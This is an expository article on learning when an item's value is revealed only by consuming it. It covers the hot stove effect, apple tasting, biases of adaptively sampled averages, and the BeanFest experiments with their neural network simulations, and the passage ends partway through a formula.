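# Learning what is worth consuming when the outcome is seen only after consumption

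## What an agent can learn when only consumption reveals value

An agent learning from selective feedback meets items one at a time, sees some of each item's features, and decides whether to take it. The agent finds out what an item is worth only by taking it and receiving the outcome, which it can then use to revise its opinion of similar items. A forager deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom is in this position. So is an employer, who sees a candidate's job performance only after hiring the candidate, as Wei (2020) notes in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*.

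Several fields have studied this problem under different names. Psychologists encountered it in experiments on reward and avoidance. In organisation science, *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) used it to offer another explanation for risk aversion and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character or culture. Computer scientists call it apple tasting, after a packer who must bite an apple to learn whether it is rotten, and *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) connects that work to spam filtering, predictive policing and forecasts of reoffending. Researchers who study lending and bail use the term selective labels for data that include outcomes only for the cases an earlier decision accepted.

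### One forager and two mushrooms

Suppose a forager finds two kinds of mushroom in a wood, one brown and one red. Six in seven brown mushrooms are sound and worth +3 to the forager, and the seventh is rotten inside and worth −4, so the average is +2. Red mushrooms are mildly poisonous, and each is worth −4. The forager can see a mushroom's colour but not its worth. Refusing a mushroom of either kind is worth 0.

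For each kind the forager keeps a value estimate, V, which is its current guess of the average reward from eating one. It eats when V is above zero and walks on when V is below. After a meal it compares the reward, r, with the reward it expected. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error, and learning moves the estimate by a fraction α of that error:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5 and the forager starts with an estimate of V = +2 for both kinds. It eats a red mushroom and receives −4. The prediction error is −4 − 2 = −6, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1. Next it eats a brown mushroom and happens to pick a rotten one, also worth −4. The same calculation lowers the estimate for brown mushrooms to −1, and the forager refuses both kinds from then on.

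The forager is right about the red mushroom and wrong about the brown one, and nothing in its experience distinguishes the two cases. Its estimate for brown mushrooms was exactly correct before the meal. Its estimate for red mushrooms is also inaccurate, since the true value is −4, but the forager only needs the right sign to refuse correctly.

A lower learning rate would have protected it from the rotten specimen, at a price. Unrolling the rule over n meals of one kind gives a weighted average,

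V = (1 − α)ⁿV₀ + Σ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱrᵢ,

where V₀ is the starting guess, rᵢ is the reward from meal i, and the sum runs over all n meals. With α = 0.5 the latest meal carries half of the total weight and the one before it a quarter. With α = 0.1 the latest meal carries only a tenth, so the rotten mushroom would have lowered the estimate from 2 to 1.4 and the forager would have gone on eating brown ones. But it would also have needed four poisonous meals, not one, to give up the red kind.

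### Selective and full feedback

The forager learns under selective feedback: it sees an item's outcome only if it takes the item. Under full feedback, it would see the outcome of every item. A companion who eats whatever the forager declines and truthfully reports the result would provide full feedback. The next brown mushroom is probably sound. If it is, the companion reports +3, the prediction error is 3 − (−1) = 4, and the estimate rises from −1 to +1, so the forager starts eating brown mushrooms again. Without the companion, the forager would leave that mushroom in the ground and the estimate would stay at −1.

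The forager can mistakenly take a bad item that it judges good (a false positive) or refuse a good item that it judges bad (a false negative).

| | The agent takes it | The agent refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good item** | Correct choice. The rewards tend to support it. | False negative. No outcome follows, so the agent gets no evidence of the mistake. |
| **Bad item** | False positive. The loss is evidence of the mistake and lowers the estimate. | Correct choice. No outcome follows, so the agent gets no confirmation either. |

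The agent discovers its mistake when it eats a bad mushroom (a false positive), but not when it refuses a good one, because refused mushrooms look the same to it whether they were good or bad (the two cells on the right). A forager can therefore work out what share of the mushrooms it ate were bad, but not what share of those it refused were good. Even if it has never eaten a bad mushroom, it may have refused any number of good ones.

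Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, used this argument to explain why people who played a game of eating or refusing beans learned the bad beans better than the good ones. They also pointed out that laboratory studies of category learning typically give full feedback, showing the right answer on every trial. According to Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, learners that avoid options with negative estimates correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, a tendency called the hot stove effect.

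*Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* (Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, 2003) describes an older example from animal learning. A rat has learned to run to the other end of its cage when a tone sounds, because a shock used to follow. The experimenter switches the shocks off, but the rat keeps running. One explanation, as with the forager, is that the rat always leaves and so never experiences the tone without the shock. Another is that running relieves the rat's fear, which is itself rewarding. If so, refusing to stay brings a reward slightly above zero, and each refusal strengthens the habit.

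People can depart from the simple model in the opposite direction. In the experiments reported in *Constructivist Coding* (*Psychological Science*), selective feedback did not impair people's performance. Besides storing the outcomes they had seen, participants used their general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience. A person who knows that most brown mushrooms in the region are edible could likewise draw on that knowledge after one rotten specimen. The update rule above cannot do this, because it changes V only when a reward arrives. Refusing therefore teaches nothing under this rule, but that is only sometimes true of actual learners.

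### Selective, noisy, delayed and sparse outcomes

Selective feedback often comes mixed with three other difficulties. They are worth keeping apart because they have different remedies.

Feedback is selective when refusing an option prevents the agent from seeing its outcome. A judge who holds a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. More cases of the same kind do not help if the judge jails all of those defendants too.

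When outcomes are noisy, the same item varies in value each time it is consumed. A restaurant that is good on average can still serve a poor dinner one evening. If a single dinner typically differs from the restaurant's average by σ, the average of n independent dinners is typically off by σ/√n, so four times as many visits halve the error. But the diner has to keep going back, which a poor first dinner discourages.

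When an outcome is delayed, other things happen before it arrives. A chess player learns the result only at the end of the game, perhaps thirty moves after the blunder that decided it. The result may be reliable, and the player sees it, but not which move caused it. Finding that cause is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a trade-off: statistical correlation between actions and outcomes is easier to learn but breaks when circumstances change, whereas causal influence is more dependable but hard to discover from associations alone. If the forager eats a red and a brown mushroom together every evening and is ill every morning, the correlation is equal evidence against both.

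Feedback is sparse when informative outcomes are rare. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes measuring this by the mutual information between actions and returns given the situation, written I(A; Z | S). This is how much one learns about the total reward that follows, Z, from knowing which action, A, the agent took in situation S. When it is close to zero for the agent's initial behaviour, the agent's experience contains almost nothing to learn from. Sparsity is also commonly defined by how many rewards are zero. In *MIRA* (2026), a paper on a learning agent with a memory, rewards are sparse when almost all of them are zero until the agent reaches its goal. The 2021 paper shows that this definition is inadequate, because adding one to every reward removes the zeros without letting the agent learn anything more.

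*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward only for complete success. On mazes, the model's score rose from 66.1 to 72.9 after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it rose only from 2.4 to 2.5. Every attempt was scored, so the feedback was not selective. But nearly all the FlowFree attempts failed alike, which left almost no successes to compare them against. The paper's remedy is partial credit for partly correct solutions. That would not help a forager that refuses to eat, because it never sees an outcome to score.

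Sparse and delayed rewards are especially easy to confuse, because a game that gives a reward only at the end seems to have both. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated them in a mathematical model. An agent chooses a sequence of movements and then receives a reward that depends mostly on whether it has ended near a target. Shrinking the target makes high rewards rarer, while adding movements puts more steps between the first decision and the reward. Learning time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d² when d is large, where d is the distance between the target and the place where the untrained agent tends to end up, in units of the target's effective width. By this approximation, learning takes nearly ten thousand times as long at d = 6 as at d = 4. Adding movements had no comparable effect. It only added a later phase in which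 the agent, having learned to reach the target, straightened its path.

This is good evidence that the two difficulties are distinct, but weaker evidence that delay causes little difficulty. The model assumes so many episodes, and such small learning steps, that chance variation averages out of every update. It would not average out for a forager that has eaten only a handful of meals and been sick once.

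### Supervised learning, bandits and exploration

In supervised learning, a learner receives examples that pair an input with its correct output. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, stress that these examples come from a fixed distribution which the learner does not control. The forager does control it, because its choices determine which mushrooms have a known outcome. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) puts a star in the learner's history wherever a refusal left the true label unknown. Dropping the starred cases and training on the rest as if they were ordinary data is what *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution, but the remaining cases are the ones the agent's earlier judgement already favoured.

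A bandit problem, in which the agent chooses among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picks, is closer. Suppose a forager chooses each day between two berry bushes. After a bad day it may abandon the better bush, but a few bad days at the other one can send it back. Refusing a mushroom, however, always pays exactly zero, so if the forager estimates that eating one pays −1, eating never comes to look like the better choice.

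*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out that accepting an item reveals whether accepting was right, and therefore whether rejecting would have been right, which is more than a bandit player sees. Rejecting reveals neither, although a wrong rejection still incurs a loss. The two problems are nonetheless related. Suppose each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct choice a loss of 0. For each item, we can subtract the loss of rejecting it from the losses of both choices. Rejecting then always has a loss of 0, while accepting has a loss of 1 for a bad item and −1 for a good one. The difference between accepting and rejecting, which is all that the decision depends on, is unchanged. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) notes that rescaling the losses turns its version of the problem into a bandit with two options, one of which always gives zero.

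The forager can correct its mistake by exploring, which means taking an item that currently looks inferior in order to learn about it. Barto and Dietterich argue that some exploration is logically unavoidable. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory recognises it on sight and can stop, but an agent looking for the better of two options has to examine both, including the worse one. The choice of what to try need not be random, but a random rule is the simplest. Suppose the forager eats a random one in twenty of the mushrooms it would otherwise refuse. After about twenty brown mushrooms it tries one, and six times in seven that mushroom is sound and raises the estimate from −1 to +1, so the forager starts eating brown mushrooms again. The same rule makes it eat one red mushroom in twenty at −4 each, an average loss of 0.2 for every red mushroom it meets, for as long as it keeps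 exploring. It cannot avoid this loss by exploring only brown mushrooms, because both estimates are −1 and it cannot tell which is wrong.

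## How noise and refusal together preserve mistakes

The forager gave up brown mushrooms because of one rotten specimen, a mistake that required both noise and refusal. Without noise, one meal would have been enough to learn what every brown mushroom is worth. Even with noise, if the forager had kept eating them, later meals would probably have corrected the estimate.

Underestimates outlast overestimates, a pattern called the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will not jump on a cold one either. According to Denrell and March, any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Risky options often look worse at first because their outcomes vary, and new options because people are still learning to use them. Competition can have the same effect, because a firm's sound methods are lost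 when it closes after one unlucky year.

### An eater that stops when it falls behind

Suppose eating an item yields +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so its average outcome is 2p − 1. The eater keeps a running total of the outcomes and stops eating the item for good once the total falls below zero. This is the same as stopping once its estimate of the item's value, the average outcome of its own meals, is negative.

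Let x be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its present level. The next meal may be a loss, with probability 1 − p, and then the fall has already happened. Or it may be a gain, with probability p, and then the total has to fall by two points. That means falling by one point twice, which has probability x². So

x = (1 − p) + p x²,

and the solutions are x = 1 and x = (1 − p)/p.

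For a good item, p is above one half and the total tends to drift upward. If x were 1, a total that kept running would be certain to reach −1, then −2, and so on without limit, which an upward drift rules out. So x is (1 − p)/p. One eater in four abandons the item when p = 0.8 (0.2/0.8), and two in three do when p = 0.6 (0.4/0.6). For a bad item, (1 − p)/p is greater than 1 and cannot be a probability, so x is 1 and every eater eventually gives up the item.

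The eater's total is always −1 when it stops, and with p = 0.4 each meal contributes −0.2 on average, so the eater stops after five meals on average. This follows from Wald's identity, by which the expected total equals the average payoff per meal times the expected number of meals, even if the eater's results determine when it stops. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a version for learners that choose among several options.

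Suppose a companion reports the outcome of every item the eater refuses, and the eater adds these outcomes to its total. The total still falls below zero at some point for just as many eaters, but it keeps moving, and for a good item it eventually rises above zero and stays there. With p = 0.6, the total moves down from a given level with probability 0.4 and is then sure to return, or moves up with probability 0.6 and then returns with probability 2/3. It therefore returns with probability 0.8, and visits each level it reaches five times on average. It reaches −1 with probability 2/3, −2 with probability 4/9, and so on. These probabilities add up to 2, so the total reaches two negative levels on average and visits each five times. The eater therefore wrongly refuses an average of ten items in its whole life.

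| Chance of +1 | Average payoff | Selective feedback | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.6 | 1 eater in 4 abandons it for good | 0.6 mistaken refusals on average |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 2 eaters in 3 abandon it for good | 10 mistaken refusals on average |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | All abandon it, after 5 meals on average | 15 mistaken meals on average |

With the bad item, full feedback increases the number of mistaken meals from five to fifteen, because the outcomes of refused items sometimes lift the total back to zero and the eater starts eating again. But the ten extra meals, at −0.2 each, lose only two points in total, whereas an eater that abandons the 0.6 item loses 0.2 on every later item it meets.

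An eater without a companion could tolerate a larger loss before stopping. If it stops only at −5, its total has to fall one point below its previous low five times, so the probability of abandoning each item is raised to the fifth power. Only 13% of eaters then abandon the 0.6 item, and one in 1,024 abandons the 0.8 item. But an eater takes 25 meals on average to give up the bad item. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off for adaptation in general. Learners that adapt slowly, imprecisely or with unreliable memories are more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with poor ones.

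### Why a sure payoff wins against a gamble with the same average

At p = 0.5, eating the item and refusing it both pay zero on average. The chance of eventually abandoning the item, (1 − p)/p, is then 1, so every eater eventually stops. Half stop after the first meal, and only about 8% are still eating after a hundred. An observer would conclude that these eaters dislike risk, although they care only about the average payoff. They stop eating because of bad results, and since refusing always pays zero, they never have a reason to switch back.

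Denrell developed a formal theory of this preference in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007). A risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same mean and a symmetric distribution, even if it learns by an optimal policy, so better exploration need not remove the effect. An optimal learner also stops sampling an option once the likely losses from further trials seem to outweigh the value of what it would learn, and some of the options it drops did poorly only by chance.

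The theory also predicts exceptions. Learners can become risk-seeking if the uncertain option is negatively skewed, with frequent small gains and rare large losses. Suppose an item yields +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, so its mean is again zero. More than half of eaters (53%) have no loss in their first six meals and would eat a seventh. If we reverse the signs, nine in ten eaters lose on the first meal and stop. The theory implies that people also take more risks when they can see the outcomes of options they passed up (full feedback).

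A learner that keeps exploring can have the same bias. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied a common algorithm called ε-greedy. In each round, it picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the option with the higher average payoff so far. They let ε shrink towards zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops trying either option. When the options are a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble on +1 or −1 at even odds, the probability that it chooses the sure payoff tends to 1.

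Their proof tracks the running total of the gamble's payoffs. When the total is above zero, the gamble has the better average, so the algorithm plays it in almost every round and the total changes quickly. When the total is below zero, the algorithm plays the gamble only when exploring, so the total changes slowly. The total therefore tends to stay below zero much longer than above it. If ε stays at 0.1, the total changes in 95% of rounds when it is positive and in 5% when it is negative. In the long run, it is positive with probability √0.05/(√0.05 + √0.95), about 19%, and the algorithm picks the gamble in about 22% of rounds instead of half. As ε shrinks toward zero, so does this share.

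If the gamble has a strictly higher mean, the algorithm eventually learns this. But when Haupt and Narayanan simulated a gamble with payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, which average +0.1, the algorithm preferred a sure 0 for a long time. They also found that an unbiased estimate does not guarantee neutral choices. Dividing each payoff by the algorithm's probability of choosing it removes the bias from the estimate, but in simulation the algorithm then favoured the gamble. Dividing by the square root of that probability made the algorithm indifferent. This correction equalises how much the total moves on either side of zero but leaves the estimate biased.

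### When disappointment only reduces sampling

Refusal is often partial. A firm disappointed by graduates of one university may still hire a few of them when its preferred candidates turn it down. Denrell used a two-period model to ask whether the bias survives when refusal is partial.

In the first period the learner observes k payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If their average is above a threshold c, the learner observes h more payoffs in the second period, and otherwise l more. It then takes the plain average of everything it has seen. The expected value of this final average is

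E = −[σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))] · exp(−c²k / 2σ²).

Since the true mean is zero, E is the bias, and it is negative whenever h is larger than l.

When k = 2, h = 10, l = 1, σ = 1 and c = 0, the average of the first two payoffs has a standard deviation of 1/√2. Half the learners have a positive average at this point, with a mean of 0.564. They then see ten more payoffs, which average zero, so the first two count for one sixth of the final average, and its mean is 0.564 × 1/6 = 0.094. The other half start with a mean of −0.564 and see only one more payoff, so the first two count for two thirds of the final average, and its mean is −0.376. The mean across both halves is −0.141, which matches the formula. By Denrell's figures, 58.7% of the final averages are negative.

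When c = 0, the bias is proportional to σ. With σ = 5 it grows to −0.705, because unlucky starts are further below the true mean. The share of negative averages stays about the same, since multiplying every payoff by five changes none of the signs. When the threshold is far from the true mean, the exponential factor makes the bias small, because almost every learner falls on the same side of the threshold and takes the same number of samples.

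Neither the normal distribution nor the sharp threshold is essential. Let u be the true mean, x̄₁ the first-period average and n(x̄₁) the number of later payoffs. Given x̄₁, the expected final average is

u + [k / (k + n(x̄₁))] (x̄₁ − u).

The fraction in brackets is the weight that the first impression keeps. If good first impressions lead to more sampling, this weight is larger when x̄₁ is low than when it is high, so the expectation falls below u. Denrell proves this for any payoff distribution with a mean, as long as n strictly increases with x̄₁. He proves the same for a learner with a fixed learning rate, like the forager, that starts with a correct estimate. Each new meal multiplies the weight of the old estimate by 1 − α, so a learner that eats less after a bad first impression keeps more of that impression.

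Denrell notes that the bias disappears in the long run because the average of a growing sample converges to the true mean. This holds only if the disappointed learners' samples also keep growing. In the example, if h rises without limit while l stays at 1, the bias grows from −0.141 to −0.188, because the lucky learners' averages go to zero while the unlucky learners' averages are still based on three payoffs.

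Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, found the same contrast in simulations. A greedy procedure always sampled the option with the best average so far. With two options whose true means were 1.0 and 0.75, the bias was −0.29 after eight rounds and still −0.2 after a thousand, because the procedure had stopped sampling options with poor early results. When the procedure picked at random in one round in ten, the bias was −0.25 after eight rounds and practically zero in long runs. Occasional random sampling is therefore enough to correct the averages eventually, although it does not make the choices neutral when the options have equal means.

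### Learners who are right on average and mostly too low

A plain average ignores how many payoffs it is based on, whereas a Bayesian learner gives less weight to small samples. The learner starts with a prior, which describes how common items of each worth are, and revises it by the rules of probability. One might expect such a learner to escape the hot stove effect.

Suppose half of all items are good, paying +1 with probability 0.6, and half are bad, paying +1 with probability 0.4, and the eater knows these figures. As before, it stops when its total falls below zero, so its record then has one more loss than gains. A record with m gains has probability pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹, where p is the item's probability of paying +1. This is 2/3 as large for a good item as for a bad one, whatever m is. An eater that quits after one meal therefore has the same weak evidence that the item is bad as one that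 quits after forty-one.

If three eaters have good items and three have bad ones, on average two of the three with good items give up, as do all three with bad items. Each of the five who gave up should believe that its item has a 40% chance of being good, because two of those five items are good. The sixth eater keeps eating and becomes almost certain that its item is good. The average belief is (5 × 40% + 100%)/6 = 50%, which matches the share of good items, even though five of the six eaters hold a belief below 50%.

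Denrell proves that the average belief always equals the prior mean, whatever the rule for further sampling. If a rational learner could predict that its belief would fall, it should lower the belief immediately, so it can never expect a change. But he also proves that most learners end below the prior mean when both payoffs and prior are normal and more favourable beliefs lead to larger samples. In one example, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and each learner sees two payoffs, then ten more or one more depending on its belief. The share of learners who end below zero is 53.4% if the payoffs have variance 1 and 57.7% if they have variance 5.

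These two results are compatible because the pessimists' beliefs are less extreme than the optimists'. With variance 1, a learner that has seen n payoffs moves its estimate n/(n + 1) of the way from the prior mean to its observed average, which is 3/4 of the way after three payoffs and 12/13 after twelve. The many learners that stopped early therefore have estimates slightly below zero, while the smaller number of optimists have estimates further above it.

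"Underestimate" here means that a belief is below the average for all items, not that it is lower than the evidence warrants. All five eaters that gave up reasoned correctly, yet two of them refuse a good item for ever. Bayesian updating makes the best use of the meals an eater has had, but an eater gets no evidence from meals it refuses. A survey that counted opinions without recording how much each person had tried would therefore show a pessimistic majority.

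### When averages come out too high

The examples so far concern an option fixed in advance and learners that sample more after good results. Nie and colleagues prove that, for many such procedures, the expected sample average of each option at a fixed time is at or below its true mean. They prove this downward bias under two conditions. First, a procedure that picks an option must also pick it if its average were higher, all else equal. Second, when the procedure passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks.

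Their smallest example has three rounds and two options, each of which pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The procedure tries both once and then tries the better one again, choosing option 1 in a tie. Option 1 therefore always gets a second trial after an initial success, but after an initial failure it gets one only if option 2 also failed. The expected average payoff observed for option 1 is 0.75 after an initial success and 0.125 after an initial failure. Overall it is 0.4375, a bias of −0.0625 from the true mean of 0.5.

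Shin and colleagues call the title of that paper misleading for practitioners, because other ways of using the same data bias averages upward. They write the bias of an option's average as minus the covariance between the average and the number of samples, divided by the expected number of samples. The bias is therefore negative when higher averages lead to more samples, and positive when high averages end the sampling early.

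A diner who tries dishes until one is good and then stops illustrates the reversal. If half of all dishes are good and the first good one is dish N, the diner's observed success rate is 1/N, which averages about 0.69, above the true rate of 0.5. Choosing an option because of its results has a similar effect. If ten options each give one payoff from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest payoff averages about 1.5. Shin and colleagues also prove that lil'UCB, a well-known algorithm for finding the best option, always overestimates, on average, the option it finally reports. The algorithm samples, stops and chooses according to its results, and in this case the upward biases outweigh the downward one.

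These results are consistent with the hot stove effect. A diner's opinion of any particular restaurant can be too low on average, while their opinion of their current favourite is too high. Nie and colleagues explain that the option that looks best in a given history has probably been lucky, but that it is a different option in different histories. People should therefore expect their favourite to be somewhat worse than its record suggests, and the options they abandoned to be better.

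Denrell's formula also gives a positive bias if h is smaller than l, that is, if a bad start leads to more sampling. For example, a buyer might inspect further deliveries only from suppliers whose first delivery looked poor. The extra inspections correct estimates that bad luck made too low, but not those that good luck made too high.

### Hot stoves and small samples in experiments

Reliance on small samples could also explain the choices of people who learn the odds from experience. They often act as though they remembered only a few past outcomes, which are unlikely to include a rare one. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) lists the resulting neglect of rare events among the most robust findings in experiments on learning from experience. Greg Barron and Ido Erev proposed the small-sample explanation, and their results suggested that the hot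 stove effect was weak by comparison.

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested that conclusion by repeating their experiment with 42 students in Kyoto. The students made 400 choices between two unmarked buttons in each of three problems and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. In the most informative problem, one button always paid 3 points and the other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. A person who remembers one random outcome from each button will prefer the gamble 80% of the time, whenever the outcome they remember from it is 4. Under the hot stove effect, people would instead prefer the certain 3 points, because a zero drives them away from the gamble and they then learn no more about it.

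Barron and Erev's participants chose the gamble 63% of the time, and Fujikawa's chose it 48% of the time. Fujikawa concluded that the two tendencies had roughly cancelled out and were about equally important. In another problem, people chose between a sure 3 and a gamble that paid 32 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Both tendencies favour the sure payoff here, and people chose the gamble only 28% of the time in the original experiment and 22% in Fujikawa's.

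Individual participants differed widely, so the averages near one half do not mean that people were indifferent. In the first problem, one participant pressed the gamble every time, and seven pressed it at most seven times in 400. Three of those seven tried it exactly once. This is roughly what we would expect if people abandoned the gamble after a bad outcome, but two of the seven never pressed it, so no bad outcome can have put them off. Without those two, the average would be just over 50%. The original 63% also came from a separate group in a different laboratory, so the comparison supports a substantial hot stove effect but does not measure it precisely.

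Showing people the payoff of the button they did not press gives a sharper test of what causes their mistakes. It should make mistakes caused by refusal rarer, but it should not cure mistakes caused by relying on small samples, because people can still neglect most of what they see. Fujikawa observes that most of the clearest demonstrations of the neglect of rare events come from experiments that showed forgone payoffs or otherwise allowed or required people to sample both options. We would expect this if the hot stove effect partly hides that neglect when people see only the payoffs of the options they choose.

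In some settings, people do not learn to avoid risk. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert, 2009) reports two experiments in which payoffs depended on a state that changed over time, and the typical participant did not become risk averse. People were less likely to repeat a risky choice after a loss than after a win, as the hot stove effect requires, but they were still more likely to take the risk after a loss than after a safe choice. Biele and colleagues could describe this behaviour with a model in which people recall a few past experiences from similar states. An old loss is also a poor guide to the next outcome when payoffs keep changing, so people have a reason to try the risky option again, unlike the eater with the running total.

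## What people and neural networks learn about good and bad items

In Fujikawa's button experiments, payoffs varied by chance, so refusal and bad luck both affected the results. Studying refusal without luck requires items whose payoffs never vary. Fazio and colleagues used such items in BeanFest, a computer game in which each bean always has the same effect. A player learns what a bean is worth from one taste but still has to recognise it among many similar ones, and confusing beans can lead to the same mistakes as bad luck.

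### Learning which beans to eat

The beans vary in shape, from circular to oblong, and in number of speckles, from one to ten. Ten levels of each make a grid of 100 possible beans. The game used 36 of these, from six separate patches of the grid. Beans from three patches added 10 units of energy, and beans from the other three took away 10. Fazio and colleagues arranged the patches so that no simple rule, such as preferring beans with more speckles, would work. They also reversed the values for half the players.

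In Experiment 1, 88 students started with 100 units of energy, lost one unit per turn and "died" if they reached zero. They earned five cents for each unit they had left at the end. After six practice beans, which they had to eat, they saw each of the 36 beans three times. If they ate a bean, the screen showed its effect for five seconds. If they refused it, that part of the screen stayed blank. Afterwards they classified 52 beans, half of them new, as good or bad without seeing any outcomes.

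The players classified 77% of the familiar bad beans correctly but only 61% of the familiar good ones, where guessing would give 50%. They ate more than 60% of all beans in the first round. They kept eating good beans at about the same rate, so their behaviour improved only because they ate fewer bad ones.

This learning gap has several possible explanations. Players might attend more closely to losses and rehearse them more. Or they might at first mistake some bad beans for good and some good beans for bad, but correct only the first kind of mistake, because they never taste the good beans they refuse. A habit of answering "bad" when unsure could also produce these figures. A player who knew 38% of the beans and called 63% of the others bad would score 77% on bad beans and 61% on good ones.

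Experiment 2, with 208 students, tested the first two explanations separately. It replaced energy and death with points, and half of the players also saw what effect each refused bean would have had. If losses attract more attention, bad beans should be easier to learn even with this full feedback. Players learned bad beans much better than good ones when they saw only the effects of the beans they accepted, but there was no difference when they saw the effects of every bean. Whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding their loss also made no difference.

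This is evidence against the idea that players paid more attention to losses, but it doesn't rule it out. Under full feedback, players learned about many of the bad beans from hypothetical losses, because they had refused those beans. If real outcomes are easier to remember than hypothetical ones, this could have offset any extra attention to losses, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly.

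Full feedback did not make players noticeably more accurate overall. Fazio and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between a player's answers and the beans' true values, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The correlation averaged 0.41 across the experiment. Judging by the spread of the scores, the averages under selective and full feedback differed by less than 0.05. Players under selective feedback therefore seem to have offset most of their extra errors on good beans by doing better on bad ones. Uncorrected false negatives explain their errors on good beans, but not why they did better on bad ones. Players may have treated their own refusals as evidence that the beans were bad.

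### Persuading people to eat more

If players learn bad beans better than good ones because they refuse to eat some beans, the gap should be smaller among players who eat more. In Experiment 3, Fazio and colleagues encouraged some of their 130 players to take risks by describing the game as a chance to win points and giving them mazes in which an animal had to reach food. The others had to avoid losing points, and the animals in their mazes had to escape from predators. The first group ate 69% of the beans and the second ate 56%. Both groups learned bad beans better, but the gap was smaller in the group that ate more.

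In Experiment 4, which had 137 players, good beans were worth +10 and bad ones −2 in one condition, and +2 and −10 in the other. Players ate 73% of the beans when they had more to gain and 63% when they had more to lose, and the gap was again smaller among those who ate more. In both experiments, differences in how much players ate statistically accounted for most or all of the effect on the gap.

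These results fit the explanation based on refusal, but a simpler one is also possible. A player who is more willing to say yes will eat more beans during the game and call more beans good afterwards, which narrows the gap even if the player has learned nothing extra. Overall accuracy did not differ between the groups in either experiment, although one would expect players who had tasted more beans to know more.

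Experiment 5 gives stronger evidence because the researchers planted specific false beliefs. Each of 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, that either recommended circular beans with few speckles or warned against them. Either kind of advice could be wrong. A second note vouched for the first.

Players who had read a false recommendation of bad beans ate more of them at first, but by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as players who had received a correct warning. Players who had read a false warning about good beans ate fewer of them from the start, and the difference persisted through all 15 encounters. In the final test they did much worse on these beans than the other three groups, which all did very well. The warning affected players' answers partly by discouraging eating, but eating did not explain the whole effect, apparently because some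 players just believed the note.

An earlier experiment with a milder note and no second player found no overall effect. About half of its players followed the advice in their first two encounters with the beans, and false warnings outlasted false recommendations only among those players. For this difference to appear, a warning therefore has to be credible enough to make people refuse the beans.

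General advice also had weak effects. Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007), in *Attitude learning through exploration*, told some of their 90 students that most beans were bad and not to eat when in doubt, and told the others that most were good and to eat when in doubt. In the first round, the students given the cautious advice ate 68% of the beans and those given the bold advice ate 73%. The learning gap was 14 percentage points after the cautious advice and 7 after the bold advice, a difference too small to be reliable. The gap disappeared among players who followed the bold advice closely, but they chose how closely to follow it.

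The averages in that study also suggest that bolder players may have changed only their answers. With bold advice, players recognised 58% of the good beans, up from 56%, and 65% of the bad ones, down from 70%. Most of the narrowing of the gap between good and bad beans therefore came from worse performance on bad beans.

The students also rated how effective and intelligent their strategy had been. The more bad beans they had eaten, the lower they rated it, with a correlation of −0.60. The share of good beans they had eaten was almost uncorrelated with their ratings (−0.04). Eiser and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight people give to bad outcomes. Another possible reason is that players could see every bad bean they had eaten but not how many good ones they had missed. Either way, a player who judges a strategy like this will tend to undervalue exploration.

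### Simulated eaters

A simulation can test whether selective feedback is enough to produce the gap without any human fear of losses. Eiser and colleagues gave the same 36 beans to a small neural network, a program that uses adjustable connections to turn numbers describing a bean into an output between 0 and 1. An output of 0.5 or more counted as eating the bean. Training adjusted the connections to bring the output closer to 0.9 for good beans and 0.1 for bad ones. The network learned from every bean under full feedback, but only from the beans it ate under selective feedback.

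The researchers ran each version ten times from different random starting points, with 5,000 passes through the beans in each run. Under full feedback, the network classified all 18 good beans and all 18 bad beans correctly. Under selective feedback, it correctly classified an average of 17.5 bad beans but only 12.6 good ones. The network still refused nearly a third of the good beans after this much training, which suggests that lack of practice may not fully explain the mistakes of human players, who met each bean just three times.

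The outputs for bad beans also stayed inaccurate, ending about 0.25 from their targets on average. Once an output fell below 0.5, the network correctly refused the bean and no longer received corrections for it.

In a second network, the researchers separated judging from eating. The program added a "hunger" bonus to its judgement of a bean and converted the sum into a probability of eating. It could therefore sometimes eat a bean that it judged to be bad. The bonus was

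H = (1 − (1 − B)E)⁵,

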